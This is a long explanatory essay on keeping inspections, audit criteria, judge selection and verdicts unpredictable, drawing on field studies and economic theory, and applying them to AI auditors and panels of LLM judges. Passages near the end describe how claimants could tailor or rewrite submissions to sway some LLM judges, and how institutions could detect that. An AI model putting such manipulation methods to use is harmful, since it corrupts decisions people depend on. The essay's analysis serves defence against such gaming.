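The researchers then fitted a model of the homes' choices and used it to simulate other timetables. They estimate that the threat of inspection under the current system saves 886 lives a year. Making an inspection equally likely every week, without adding inspections, would save another 92, about as many as carrying out 10% more inspections. Fixing the date in advance would save about 13% fewer lives than the current system. Surprise helps in the model because each increase in the risk of inspection raises effort by less than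 the one before, so a modest risk all year produces more effort than a high risk for a few months.

Unpredictability makes the regulator slightly less well informed, because some homes go a long time without a visit. On average, inspections currently explain about 56.3% of the variation in a home's quality. With unpredictable timing, that would fall to 54.8%.

The estimate of lives saved comes from a simulation, since no regulator has tried the constant-risk timetable. But the observed cycle in effort is already a reason to trust a good inspection report less. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that the usual build-up of effort before an inspection lowers the chance of a citation for a given deficiency by an average of 19%, so the report describes a home at close to its best. The estimates also suggest that late preparation is effective. In the model, the current week's effort makes up three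 quarters of the accumulated effort that affects the result, which resembles Ball and Knoepfle's cramming case.

Researchers can rarely observe what firms do between inspections. Gandhi and colleagues name one exception, economist Eric Zou's 2021 study of air pollution under the US Clean Air Act. Where official monitors record pollution only every sixth day, a polluter that knows the schedule has five unmonitored days between readings. Zou used satellite measurements of air quality to identify non-compliance on those days.

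### Moving the checkpoints in Rajasthan

Police in the Indian state of Rajasthan let researchers compare predictable roadblocks with surprise ones. According to *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, 123 of 183 police stations were told to set up roadblocks and test drivers for alcohol. Some stations always used the site that the local police chief thought best for catching drunk drivers, on the same day every week. Others picked one of the chief's three best sites at random each time. The researchers also varied the frequency from one to three nights a week.

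*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) credits the rotating checkpoints with a 17% fall in accidents at night and a 25% fall in deaths, and finds no significant effect from the fixed ones. J-PAL, citing a 2014 version, gives those percentages for the whole programme and reports larger reductions from rotating checkpoints, 29% for accidents and 30% for deaths. In both accounts, only the rotating checkpoints worked.

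Drivers seem to have learned to avoid the fixed sites. More frequent roadblocks at those sites led to fewer drunk drivers caught per night, and the gap between fixed and rotating sites widened as the weeks passed. Daylight accidents rose by nearly 10% in the areas with rotating checkpoints, so some of the drinking may have moved to the daytime. After the programme ended, its effect took about 91 days to disappear.

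The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of surprise, because a station with rotating checkpoints covered three roads and one with fixed checkpoints covered only one. Part of the benefit may have come from reaching more drivers, which the police could also have done by rotating among the three roads on a published timetable. But a driver with the timetable could have picked a clear road every night, so wider coverage alone probably would not have worked for long.

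A random timetable also deters people only if the police carry out the roadblocks on it. In the trial, dedicated teams, whom the police tracked by GPS and could reward with a transfer to a better posting, were 28 percentage points more likely than ordinary station officers to carry out an assigned roadblock.

### What Chilean fish sellers learned from inspectors

Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it breeds. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries service to vary how it enforced the ban in 2015. Fish vendors travel in groups around a circuit of street markets. Of 106 circuits, the researchers assigned 83 to receive inspections, 39 on a predictable schedule and 44 on an unpredictable one. Separately, they assigned 34 of the 83 to frequent inspections and 49 to one visit a week. A vendor caught selling hake faced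 a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings. To measure sales independently of the inspectors, the researchers sent trained surveyors who posed as shoppers and tried to buy hake.

Unpredictable inspections cut the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points compared with circuits that had neither inspections nor a public information campaign. Predictable inspections cut it by 6 points, too little to distinguish from zero. If predictability made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Vendors on predictable circuits could keep selling at markets that inspectors did not visit, and the researchers saw them do this. That evidence is not experimental, because the fisheries service chose which markets to visit within a circuit.

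Vendors also learned how to pass an inspection. Some hid the hake in a cooler behind the stall. Others put it on ice and said they had frozen it in August, before the ban, an excuse inspectors often accepted. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the inspected stalls that still sold hake were hiding it or passing it off as frozen. Nobody did either in uninspected markets far from inspected ones.

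Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak model this as two kinds of learning. After each visit, a vendor re-estimates the chance of another and learns more about what inspectors overlook. Suppose a day's hake is worth $30 to a vendor who expects an inspection on 20% of days. Selling openly would cost an average of $40 a day in fines, so the vendor stops. Later the vendor learns that hiding the fish, at a cost of $5 a day in lost sales, avoids the fine half the time. The average cost of selling falls to $25 a day, and the vendor starts again. Another inspection could lead the vendor to stop or to keep selling, depending on whether it raises the expected risk more than it improves the hiding.

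This could explain why frequent inspections seemed to work less well. They reduced sales by 7 percentage points, compared with 16 for weekly ones. The researchers conclude that an auditor can do better by holding some checks back, even when each takes very few resources. But the evidence for this is weak, since a gap that large would arise by chance 28% of the time if frequency made no difference. In their simulations, frequent inspections do worse at first but overtake weekly ones once vendors have learned all the available tricks.

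In Rajasthan, rotating checkpoints worked better when roadblocks were more frequent. This is probably because a drunk driver has few ways to fool a breathalyser, whereas a fish vendor can hide fish in a cooler. Extra checks are safer when they can teach people only where the next check might be, and not how to get through it undetected.

The shoppers' reports also show why an inspector's own records can mislead. In circuits with inspections but no public information campaign, sales of hake on open display fell by 18 percentage points. When hidden and "frozen" fish were included, the fall was 13 points and not statistically significant. An official who judged the programme by the fish on display would have overestimated its success.

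### When inspectors already know where to look

Surprise about the timing of a visit is different from choosing at random whom to visit. Esther Duflo and co-authors studied pollution inspections at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Extra inspections that the researchers assigned at random did less to reduce pollution than those the regulator's staff targeted themselves.

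Inspectors often know which plants have old equipment or a history of complaints, and random selection doesn't use that information. Suppose 5 plants out of 100 cause most of the pollution. Twenty random visits will reach one of them on average. If the inspectors can use what they know to pick 20 plants that include four of the five, the same number of visits will reach four. Random selection would have to deter the other plants very effectively to make up the difference.

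A plant that knows what makes inspectors suspicious can evade targeted inspections by avoiding those signs. An auditor can limit this by giving every plant a small chance of a visit and suspicious plants a higher one. If the auditor also picks the dates at random, a plant that expects a visit still does not know when to clean up.

### From inspectors to AI auditors

An AI auditor faces the cramming problem whenever a company can put things in order shortly before an audit. The company might tidy its documents, add staff to review its software's decisions or switch off a risky feature for a week. If the auditor can see only current conditions, it should keep the date uncertain.

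The date of an inspection matters less when the auditor can read reliable records of the past. Suppose a company's system logs every decision as it happens, and the company cannot edit the log. The auditor can announce its visit months ahead and then choose at random which weeks to examine. The company does not know on any given day whether the auditor will read that day's entries, so it has the same reason to behave well as under surprise inspections. Gandhi and colleagues could see the slack weeks in nursing homes because payroll records covered every day. An AI auditor could read such records routinely, though it would still depend on someone to make sure they were true.

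AI companies now face a similar choice about human evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside these companies with access like an employee's. It lists four options for timing their visits: when the developer chooses, periodically, after particular events, or unannounced when the evaluator chooses. Because AI capabilities change quickly, it recommends continuous assessment, with periodic reviews and follow-up after incidents as an interim measure.

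They want evaluators to examine, among other things, how well a company monitors and restricts its own AI agents. The company does this work to prevent breakdowns, so Ball and Knoepfle's model gives some reason to prefer unannounced visits to periodic ones where continuous assessment is impractical. But in that model, the inspected agent loses the job after failing an inspection, and an invited evaluator cannot impose that penalty. And if poor monitoring seldom leaves evidence, the model may favour periodic visits instead.

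The lesson from Chile about loopholes probably applies even more to software. Two human inspectors may search a stall differently, and either may look in the cooler next time. An AI auditor that examines every company the same way has the same blind spots everywhere, so a trick that works for one company will work for others, whenever the audit happens. Companies that can query the auditor themselves can find the trick before any visit.

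The field studies varied when and where inspectors checked, and sometimes whom they checked, but did not change the standard. Chilean vendors already knew about the September ban. Indian police applied a legal limit of 30 mg of alcohol per 100 ml of blood, and nursing home inspectors follow a manual of almost 900 pages. The results therefore support making an AI auditor's dates or sample unpredictable, but they do not support hiding its criteria or randomizing its verdicts. They are even less relevant to an arbiter, because both parties to a dispute already know that a ruling is coming.

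## Keeping the criteria or the choice of judge uncertain

An auditor can announce its visit and publish every requirement but leave open which ones it will check, as in an exam. An arbiter has less freedom because it must rule on every issue the parties raise, but it can leave open which judge will rule.

### Ten requirements and three checks

Suppose a safety standard has ten requirements and an auditor has time to examine three at each firm. The auditor fines the firm 10 for each failure found. A firm meets a requirement if doing so costs less than the expected fine for neglecting it.

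If the auditor announces in advance which three of the ten requirements it will check, the firm pays 10 for each of those it neglects and nothing for neglecting the other seven. If the auditor instead draws the three at random after the firm has done its work, each requirement has a 30% chance of being checked, so neglecting it costs 3 on average. When meeting a requirement costs 2, the firm meets all ten under the random draw but only three under the announced list. When meeting a requirement costs 4, the firm still meets the three on the announced list, but it meets none under the random draw because the average fine of 3 is cheaper.

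An intermediate option is for the auditor to announce a shortlist of requirements and draw its checks from that. If each requirement costs the firm 4 to meet, the auditor could list seven and check three. The expected fine for neglecting any one of them would be about 4.3, so the firm would meet all seven. A shortlist of eight would be too long, because the expected fine would fall to 3.75, less than the cost of meeting the requirement. With m checks, a fine of F and a cost of c per requirement, the shortlist must contain fewer than mF/c requirements, which here is 7.5.

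In practice, costs differ between firms and the auditor doesn't know them. If some firms pay 2 per requirement and the rest pay 4, a draw from all ten beats the announced list of three when more than 30% of firms have the lower cost, and beats the shortlist of seven when more than 70% do.

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2006) applies this reasoning to roads and schools. If the ten requirements are stretches of road and the three checks are patrol cars, hidden patrols slow drivers everywhere when drivers gain little from speeding. When they gain more, hidden patrols slow nobody, and the police do better to announce where the patrols are and keep three stretches safe. Lazear concludes that incentives need to be concentrated for people who find the required behaviour burdensome. Students who find learning hard should therefore be told exactly what a test will cover,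 even though their teachers will then teach little else. For students who learn easily, it is better to keep the questions undisclosed.

The choice also affects what a pass shows. Passing an announced check shows that a firm met the three announced requirements, but gives no evidence about the other seven. If the three are drawn at random, a firm that had neglected five of the ten would pass only 8% of the time, while one that had neglected a single requirement would pass 70% of the time. A pass on a random check is therefore good evidence against widespread neglect but weak evidence of full compliance.

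All of this assumes that the auditor can tell whether a firm has met a requirement or only documented it. If a firm can produce convincing paperwork for any requirement at a cost of 1, the random draw only leads it to produce ten sets of paperwork. Uncertainty about the criteria spreads a firm's effort across more requirements without ensuring that the firm meets any of them.

### When only the agent knows which task is easier

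The firms in this example find every requirement equally costly. More often, a party finds some easier than others and the auditor doesn't know which. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study this problem with a model of an employer who wants an agent to balance his effort between two tasks, as a hospital wants both short waiting times and good care. Half of all agents find the first task easier and half the second, and only the agent knows which kind he is. Effort on the harder task is λ times as burdensome for him. The employer sees an imperfect measure of the results on each task.

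If the employer publishes a rule that pays the same rate for both tasks, the agent works only on the one he finds easier. Offering two contracts, each paying more for a different task, doesn't solve this, because an agent does better by picking the contract that pays more for his easier task and ignoring the other task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published rules gets both kinds of agent to work on both tasks when pay rises linearly with each result.

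Now suppose the employer commits to tossing a coin to decide which task will count, and the agent must work before he learns the result. He will earn either a lot or nothing if he works on only one task, but about the same either way if he divides his effort. An agent who dislikes risk will therefore balance his effort between the tasks.

In this version, the agent puts ln(λ)/(rβ) more effort into the easier task than into the harder one, where β is the pay per unit of result and r measures how much he dislikes risk. Suppose the harder task is 20% more tiring (λ = 1.2) and β is 1. With r at 4, the coin toss leads him to put 0.23 into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one. Under a published rule that tired him equally, he would put 0.45 into the easier task and nothing into the harder one. With r at 1, his efforts under the coin toss are 0.31 and 0.12, and with r at 0.4 he ignores the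 harder task even then.

The insurance is incomplete, and the agent wants higher pay for the remaining risk. Some of that risk comes from the coin toss, and the rest comes from measurement error. His pay now depends heavily on one imperfect measure, whereas under an even-handed rule the errors in the two measures would partly cancel out. A published rule is therefore better if the employer knows which task the agent finds easier, if the agent hardly minds risk, or if his preference between the tasks is stronger than the employer's wish for balance.

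When the employer values balance highly enough, the coin toss works better if the agent finds the tasks almost equally hard, because a little uncertainty is then enough to balance his effort. It also works better if he strongly dislikes risk and the measures are precise. The same is true if measurement errors are small or affect both tasks alike, since averaging them would then gain little. In the extreme versions of these cases, the employer does almost as well as if it knew which task each agent found easier.

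Risk aversion matters for AI judges because the parties they judge vary widely in size. A small contractor with one important case has good reason to prepare for every criterion, but a company with thousands of cases can expect good and bad draws to average out, so random weights will do less to make it balance its effort across the criteria. The draw of three requirements from ten does not depend on risk aversion in this way, because meeting one of those requirements doesn't make the next one harder to meet.

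Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that if the employer could publish a rule of any complexity, it could give the agent the same incentives as an opaque rule does, for less money. They set such rules aside because people would struggle to understand them, but some are quite simple. For example, an AI system that grades essays for evidence and clarity could announce that only the lower of the two scores will count. This would discourage students from neglecting either one, without making them guess how they will be graded.

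The employer in the model doesn't have to choose the pay rule at random. In an earlier version of the paper, the employer chose it after seeing the results, and this made the agent balance its effort across tasks even more. The employer would pick whichever rule was cheaper, which meant rewarding the task the agent had neglected. A judge that chose its criteria after reading the submissions could do the same, but it could also choose criteria to suit a party it favoured, and a random draw removes that suspicion.

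### Unpredictable procedures in financial audits

Ederer and colleagues trace the case for hiding the questions to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every subject if they could not know which ones the examiners would test. Financial auditors have a professional duty to apply a similar idea.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. In *The Auditor's Responses to the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2010), it told auditors to include "an element of unpredictability" in the procedures they choose from year to year. They could test accounts they would normally skip as too small or too safe, arrive unannounced, or change which of a company's sites they visited.

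The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has kept the same idea in ISA 240 (Revised), its new standard on fraud. *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), which applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, requires auditors to make the nature, timing and extent of their procedures partly unpredictable when they respond to the risk of fraud. The board reasons that people who know the auditor's usual procedures are better placed to hide fraud. For example, a finance manager who knows that the auditor never looks at invoices under $10,000 can split a fake payment of $50,000 into six smaller ones.

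These standards make the auditor's methods unpredictable but leave the accounting rules public. A company still knows how it must report its revenue, even if it cannot tell which invoices the auditor will ask for. An AI auditor could do the same by publishing every criterion it might apply to a firm and hiding only which ones it will test in a given audit.

Neither standard requires a random draw, though. The IAASB leaves the amount of unpredictability to the auditor's professional judgement. An auditor who tries to be unpredictable may still have habits that a long-term client would notice, which software avoids by picking sites at random.

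One of the board's examples is running automated tools over an entire set of transactions to look for anomalies. This surprises a client used to small samples, but only until it becomes routine. After that, the tool's value comes from checking every transaction, and a client that has learned the tool's threshold for an anomaly can keep its fraud just below it.

### A secret formula or a public draw

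Tax authorities also hide what makes a return look suspicious. *Ambiguity About Audit Probability, Tax Compliance, and Taxpayer Welfare* (Snow and Warren, 2005) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selected returns to audit. It chose some at random and others with a "closely guarded formula" that flagged returns above certain thresholds for income, deductions and credits. A taxpayer who knew the threshold for deductions could claim just below it. The IRS used its random audits to measure compliance and update the formula. If it had audited only suspicious returns, it would have learned little about the evasion that the formula missed.

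A secret of this kind can be cheap to uncover. Suppose the auditor with ten requirements secretly picks three and examines the same three every year. A firm that can meet each requirement for 2 might neglect all ten for a year. It saves 20 and pays 30 in fines, but the fines reveal which three the auditor examines. From then on, it meets only those three and saves 14 a year, so by the next audit it has more than recovered its loss of 10. The firm can also share what it learned with its competitors or sell it to them.

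If the auditor draws a new three for each audit, last year's fines say nothing about this year's requirements.

An LLM judge's hidden criteria are usually a few paragraphs in its instructions, which an employee could copy in seconds. An operator could instead publish a bank of fifty criteria and draw ten at random for each submission after it arrives. If somebody leaked a draw early, only that case would be compromised. Outsiders would still need a way to check that the draw was honest.

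Secrecy about the odds of an audit is harder to justify than secrecy about a particular draw. In Snow and Warren's model, making the odds vaguer increases compliance among taxpayers who dislike unknown odds, reduces it among those who like them, and has no effect on the rest. In two experiments they cite, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss, about three quarters and two thirds of participants disliked unknown odds, while 5% and 9% liked them. But other experiments, which estimate a typical person's preferences, suggest that people like vagueness when a loss is unlikely. Snow and Warren conclude that making the odds more uncertain may not be an effective policy. They also cite an experiment in which purely random audits produced more compliance than two rules that targeted particular taxpayers.

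An auditor that keeps the number of checks secret runs the same risk. A firm that expects three checks out of ten meets every requirement that costs less than 3, but if it wrongly expects only one check, it neglects every requirement that costs more than 1.

### Ninety-nine disputes and three models

An arbitral institution can choose the judge at random instead of the issues. Whether this matters depends on how differently the available judges decide. Kleros, a dispute resolution platform that assigns cases to randomly selected panels of jurors recruited online, tested this with real cases. Its founder and two colleagues describe the results in *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, published by Wolters Kluwer.

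Researchers gave AI models the same case files and decision rules that human jurors had used in 99 disputes between a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange and its customers, over matters such as unauthorized withdrawals and failed transfers. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the human jurors' record. The next version of Claude, Opus 4.8, reached the same verdict as Opus 4.7 in 88 of the 99 cases. Of the 11 verdicts that changed, ten moved from the customer to the exchange and one moved the other way, so the exchange's share of wins rose from 86% to 95%.

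Some of those changes may be verdict noise. But noise should move verdicts in both directions about equally often, and would produce a split as uneven as ten to one only about 1% of the time. The models' written reasoning also points to a real difference. One customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and the platform produced no evidence that the customer had authorized it. The older version treated this as a strong sign of fraud and found for the customer. The newer one also found the platform's defence weak but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim.

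The experiment shows that a party could gain a lot by choosing the model, though it does not show which version was right. Suppose a platform expects 1,000 disputes worth $500 each. At the rates in the experiment, it would lose about 141 of them if Claude Opus 4.7 decided them and about 30 if ChatGPT 5.5 did. Naming ChatGPT rather than Claude in its terms of service would save the platform about $55,000 without any improvement in its conduct or even its submissions. The Wolters Kluwer article adds that new versions arrive on a schedule the parties do not control, so a clause that names a model today may produce different results within months.

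If the institution draws one of the two models at random for each case after both sides have filed, as many courts do with human judges, the platform should expect about 86 losses whichever model it prefers. The platform then has an incentive to influence which models are in the pool. In a pool of ten, replacing a model that upholds 14% of claims with one that upholds 3% lowers the average by 1.1 percentage points, so lobbying for a particular model is worth about a tenth as much to the platform as choosing it outright. A platform that could choose every model in the pool would regain the full advantage of choosing its judge.

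The Kleros team recommends panels of several models, which they expect to average out individual leanings. Their employer's business relies on panels, so they have a reason to favour the idea. The effect looks more complicated in their own results. The two versions of Claude both upheld the same four consumer claims, and ChatGPT upheld three. A majority vote of the three models would have upheld between four and seven claims, depending on which three ChatGPT upheld, while the models' average was just over seven. A majority vote follows the middle of the panel, so when most of the models lean towards the platform, the panel does too.

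### Drawing one model or asking them all

A panel and a random draw protect against gaming in different ways. Suppose nine models would all reject a weak claim as first drafted, and the claimant finds an edit that reverses some of their verdicts. The table shows the edited claim's chance of winning under three arrangements.

| Models whose verdict the edit reverses | One model drawn at random | Three models drawn, majority decides | All nine vote, majority decides |
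|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 of 9 | 33% | 23% | 0% |
| 5 of 9 | 56% | 60% | 100% |
| 9 of 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full panel is best against tricks that work on only a few models. If the contractor with the $18,000 claim has an edit that sways one model in nine, the edit is worth $2,000 on average when the institution draws a single model and nothing when the full panel decides. The full panel is the worst arrangement against a trick that works on five of the nine, because it turns a likely win into a certain one. The full panel also involves no randomness, so a party with access to the same nine models can work out the verdict in advance, apart from any verdict noise.

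In a close case, where the nine models initially split five to four against the claimant, an edit that reverses one of the five votes would win the claimant the case before the full panel. If one model were drawn at random to decide, the same edit would raise the claimant's chance of winning from 44% to 56%. So a party has most reason to tailor its submission to a full panel when it expects a close vote, and an institution worried about this can draw a smaller panel from a larger pool.

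Every entry in the last row of the table is the same, so the value of both draws and panels depends on how much the models' weaknesses overlap.

### Models that share their blind spots

Researchers have measured this overlap for ordinary mistakes by calculating the correlation between two judges' errors. The correlation is 0 if one judge's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 if both always go wrong on the same cases. A panel of n judges with an average correlation of ρ provides about as much independent information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) judges whose errors are unrelated.

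*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The answer given by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

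The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The human annotators disagreed on many of the questions, so some answers marked wrong were only minority views. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, but independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed, which is a reason for caution in relying on panels.

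Stronger models do not solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. A panel of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average accuracy of 92%, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. Across the six leading models in the study, those from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

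Mixing strong and weak models helped more. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one (which anyone can download and run) was only 0.07. Adding five small models to the six leading ones raised the panel's information from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the GPT, Claude and Grok panel reached 93.3%. On a second set of examples, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

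An institution that draws a single model cannot benefit from this as a panel can, because no other judges can outvote a weak model's mistakes. The eleven models in the mixed pool were right 78% of the time on average, against 89% for the six leading ones. Adding weak models to the pool would make one party's tricks less reliable by making verdicts less accurate for everyone.

These studies measured mistakes on ordinary examples, not ones designed to fool the judges. Two models that make the same mistakes on ordinary examples might still fall for different tricks, and two that make different mistakes might fall for the same ones. An average correlation can also hide the pattern that matters most for gaming. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a smaller group of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. A trick that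 works on exactly five of nine judges is an example, because those five form a majority.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find the mistakes that judges share. An institution could adapt this test to detect gaming by taking old claims that deserved to fail, rewriting them in a more confident tone or with irrelevant legal citations, and counting how many models in the pool reverse their verdicts. A random draw or a panel vote offers real protection against a rewrite that works on one model in nine, but does little to stop one that works on eight. In that case, the institution needs to correct the models or their instructions.

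## Verdicts that are partly random

An institution that picks the judge or the checks at random makes its verdicts uncertain indirectly. It could also randomize the verdict itself, so that a borderline submission passes only some of the time even when everyone knows the judge and the criteria. This can be worth doing even though it seems certain to cause more mistakes, because a fixed line between pass and fail gives people who would fail a reason to pay for a pass.

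### A line that people can pay to cross

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules when people change their features in response to the rule. In the standard model, the judge publishes its rule first, and each person then decides whether to spend money or effort to look better, which changes their score but not their merits.

Suppose an AI judge scores grant applications from 0 to 10, and an application with a true score of at least 6 deserves approval. Approval is worth 1 to the applicant. Polishing the text raises the score at a cost of 0.5 per point, so no applicant will add more than two points. Every one-point band of the scale holds the same number of applicants, which we set to 1.

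If the judge approves everyone who scores 6 or more, all applicants with a true score above 4 can reach the cutoff with polish, so the judge wrongly approves everyone between 4 and 6. Raising the cutoff to 8, which only applicants above 6 can reach, makes every verdict correct. But deserving applicants between 6 and 8 then have to spend effort or money on polish that improves nothing. They spend 0.5 on average, and there are two bands of them, so the total is 1.

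The judge could instead let the chance of approval rise steadily from 0 at a score of 5 to 1 at a score of 7, for example by drawing the cutoff at random between 5 and 7 after each application arrives. An applicant with a score of 5.5 then has a 25% chance. Paying 0.5 for another point would raise the chance to 75%, which is worth exactly 0.5, so the applicant would gain nothing. A slightly wider range would make polishing a clear loss. However, the judge would get some verdicts near 6 wrong, approving a quarter of the applicants between 5 and 6 and rejecting a quarter of those between 6 and 7, for a total error of 0.5.

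| Rule | Wrong verdicts | Deserving applicants' costs | Total loss | Approvals that are deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Cutoff at 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Chance rising from 5 to 7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 94% |

The random rule has the smallest total loss, but the cutoff at 8 produces the most credible approvals. Chance helps here by sparing deserving applicants an expense. An applicant with a true score of 6.2 would have to pay 0.9 to pass the cutoff at 8, which leaves a gain of 0.1. Under the random rule they pay nothing and pass 60% of the time, for an average gain of 0.6, though one may still object to refusing them by lot the other 40% of the time.

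### When the best rule leaves nothing to gain from gaming

The example illustrates a general theorem. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus what qualified people (but not unqualified people) spend on gaming it. They prove that at least one of the rules with the highest possible efficiency gives nobody a reason to game it. The theorem applies when the judge ranks people on a single scale. It assumes that people spend nothing to lower their score and never spend less by raising it in two steps than in one.

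The proof converts any rule into one that nobody games. The judge gives each person the chance of approval they would have had after gaming, minus the effort and expense of gaming. Unqualified people pass no more often than before. Qualified people may pass less often, but they never lose more in approval chances than they save in effort and expense.

With the cutoff at 8, an applicant on 7 used to give up 0.5 for certain approval and now gets a 50% chance without giving up anything. Doing the same for everyone makes the chance of approval rise from 0 at 6 to 1 at 8, and the total loss is still 1. But all the mistakes now fall on deserving applicants, so the judge can halve the loss by moving the whole slope down a point, to run from 5 to 7, which gives the rule in the table.

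The theorem no longer holds if a qualified person's spending on gaming counts for less than an equal loss of accuracy. In the example, the random rule still beats the cutoff at 8 as long as that spending gets more than half the weight of accuracy. A judge that cares only about accuracy should choose the cutoff at 8.

This conclusion changes when gaming is easier. Suppose that applicants use AI to rewrite their text, so an extra point takes only 0.1 units of effort. The cutoff would have to be 16 to keep out everyone below 6, but the scale ends at 10. Any cutoff on the scale lets practically everybody through, and 60% of the verdicts are wrong. The best fixed rule is to reject everyone, which is wrong 40% of the time and makes the judge pointless. If the chance of approval instead rises from 0 at a score of 2 to 80% at a score of 10, only 24% of the verdicts are wrong, and nobody gains by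 gaming the score. Three quarters of the people the judge approves then deserve approval, compared with 40% of all applicants.

Braverman and Garg use the example of judging people's intelligence by the number of books in their study. As books get cheaper, the judge has to demand more of them, until they no longer fit in the room. So randomness makes verdicts more credible when gaming is so easy that no fixed standard can keep undeserving people out. The verdicts are still worse than they would be if gaming were hard. Braverman and Garg prove that making gaming easier can never raise the best achievable efficiency.

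The judge also has to know roughly what gaming costs. Suppose it sets the slope from 5 to 7 because it believes gaming costs 0.5 per point, but the true cost is 0.4. Each point on the slope then adds more to the chance of approval than it costs, so everyone above 4.5 games their score up to 7 and passes for certain. The total loss rises from 0.5 to 1.7, which is worse than the 1.3 lost with the cutoff at 8. A wider slope, from 4.75 to 7.25, would have prevented the gaming and lost about 0.63. Since the cost of gaming is hard to measure and tends to fall as software improves, a judge that uses chance should make the slope wider than its best estimate suggests.

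### Why the judge would want its cutoff back

A random rule has the same weakness as an announced rate of inspection. Once it has stopped applicants from gaming, the judge can trust their scores, and a sharp cutoff at 6 would sort them perfectly. The judge can then see that an applicant who scored 6.4 but was rejected by the draw is deserving. Applicants who expect the judge to overturn such rejections will start gaming again.

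Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed rule, the judge can do still better by breaking its promise to use that rule after people have responded. They also name two outside obstacles to random rules. First, the law may require identical applicants to receive identical outcomes. Second, where many judges decide independently, as in university admissions, a rule that discourages gaming must account for how many judges each person can try. A single institution must also prevent rejected applicants from resubmitting for a new draw.

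Software can follow a random rule as easily as a random inspection plan, but a human reviewer with the power to change the result may bring back the sharp cutoff. An arbitrator who sees in a draft award that a good claim failed only because of the random draw has a strong reason to reverse the result. If arbitrators do this regularly, parties will learn that the draw doesn't matter.

Braverman and Garg suggest adding noise to what the judge sees and leaving the decision rule unchanged. Suppose the judge observes each score with a random error of up to one point in either direction. Applicants can raise their score but cannot affect the error. If the judge approves everyone whose observed score is at least 6, an applicant who scores 5.5 passes 25% of the time and one who scores 6.5 passes 75% of the time. These are the same chances as under the random rule, but now the judge has no reason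 to change its mind, because an applicant with an observed score of 6.3 has a 65% chance of being deserving. Institutions may find it easier to restrict what a judge sees than to make it ignore what it knows.

An AI auditor could get this kind of noise by reading only a random sample of a company's records. It would then have no better information that could lead it to depart from its rule. This stops working if the auditor can average as many samples as it likes, because the errors would cancel out.

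Noise can also reduce unfairness between people who can game a judge easily and people who find it harder. Suppose some applicants have no help with their writing and need one unit of effort for each extra point. Under the cutoff at 8, they will add at most one point, so the judge rejects those between 6 and 7 even though they deserve approval. Equally good applicants who need only half a unit per point get through. If the chance of approval rises with the score instead, neither group games the judge and both face the same odds. Braverman and Garg give examples in which the right amount of noise makes a judge equally accurate for two equally qualified groups. In some examples, it also makes the judge more accurate overall.

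### Two rules that are hard to game together

Real submissions have more than one feature, and a judge may have several good ways to read them. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the analysis to any number of features and any family of rules. The judge picks a rule at random for each case, using published odds. With the best choice of odds, this is at least as accurate as the best fixed rule, because the judge can put all the probability on that rule.

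They give two conditions that together guarantee that randomness improves accuracy. The first is that the best fixed rule still makes mistakes after people game it. The second is that there are at least two equally good fixed rules that people would game in different ways. The grant example doesn't meet the first condition, because the cutoff at 8 makes no mistakes. Randomness could save applicants money there, but it couldn't make the verdicts more accurate.

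To illustrate a case that meets both conditions, suppose a lender can judge small firms by their bank statements or by their customer reviews. Either source perfectly separates good firms from bad ones if nobody tampers with it. A loan is worth 1 to a bad firm, and faking either source costs 0.6. If the lender always uses bank statements, every bad firm fakes them and gets a loan. If the lender instead tosses a coin to choose the source after the firm has applied, faking one source costs 0.6 for an expected gain of 0.5, and faking both costs 1.2 for a gain of 1, so bad firms fake neither.

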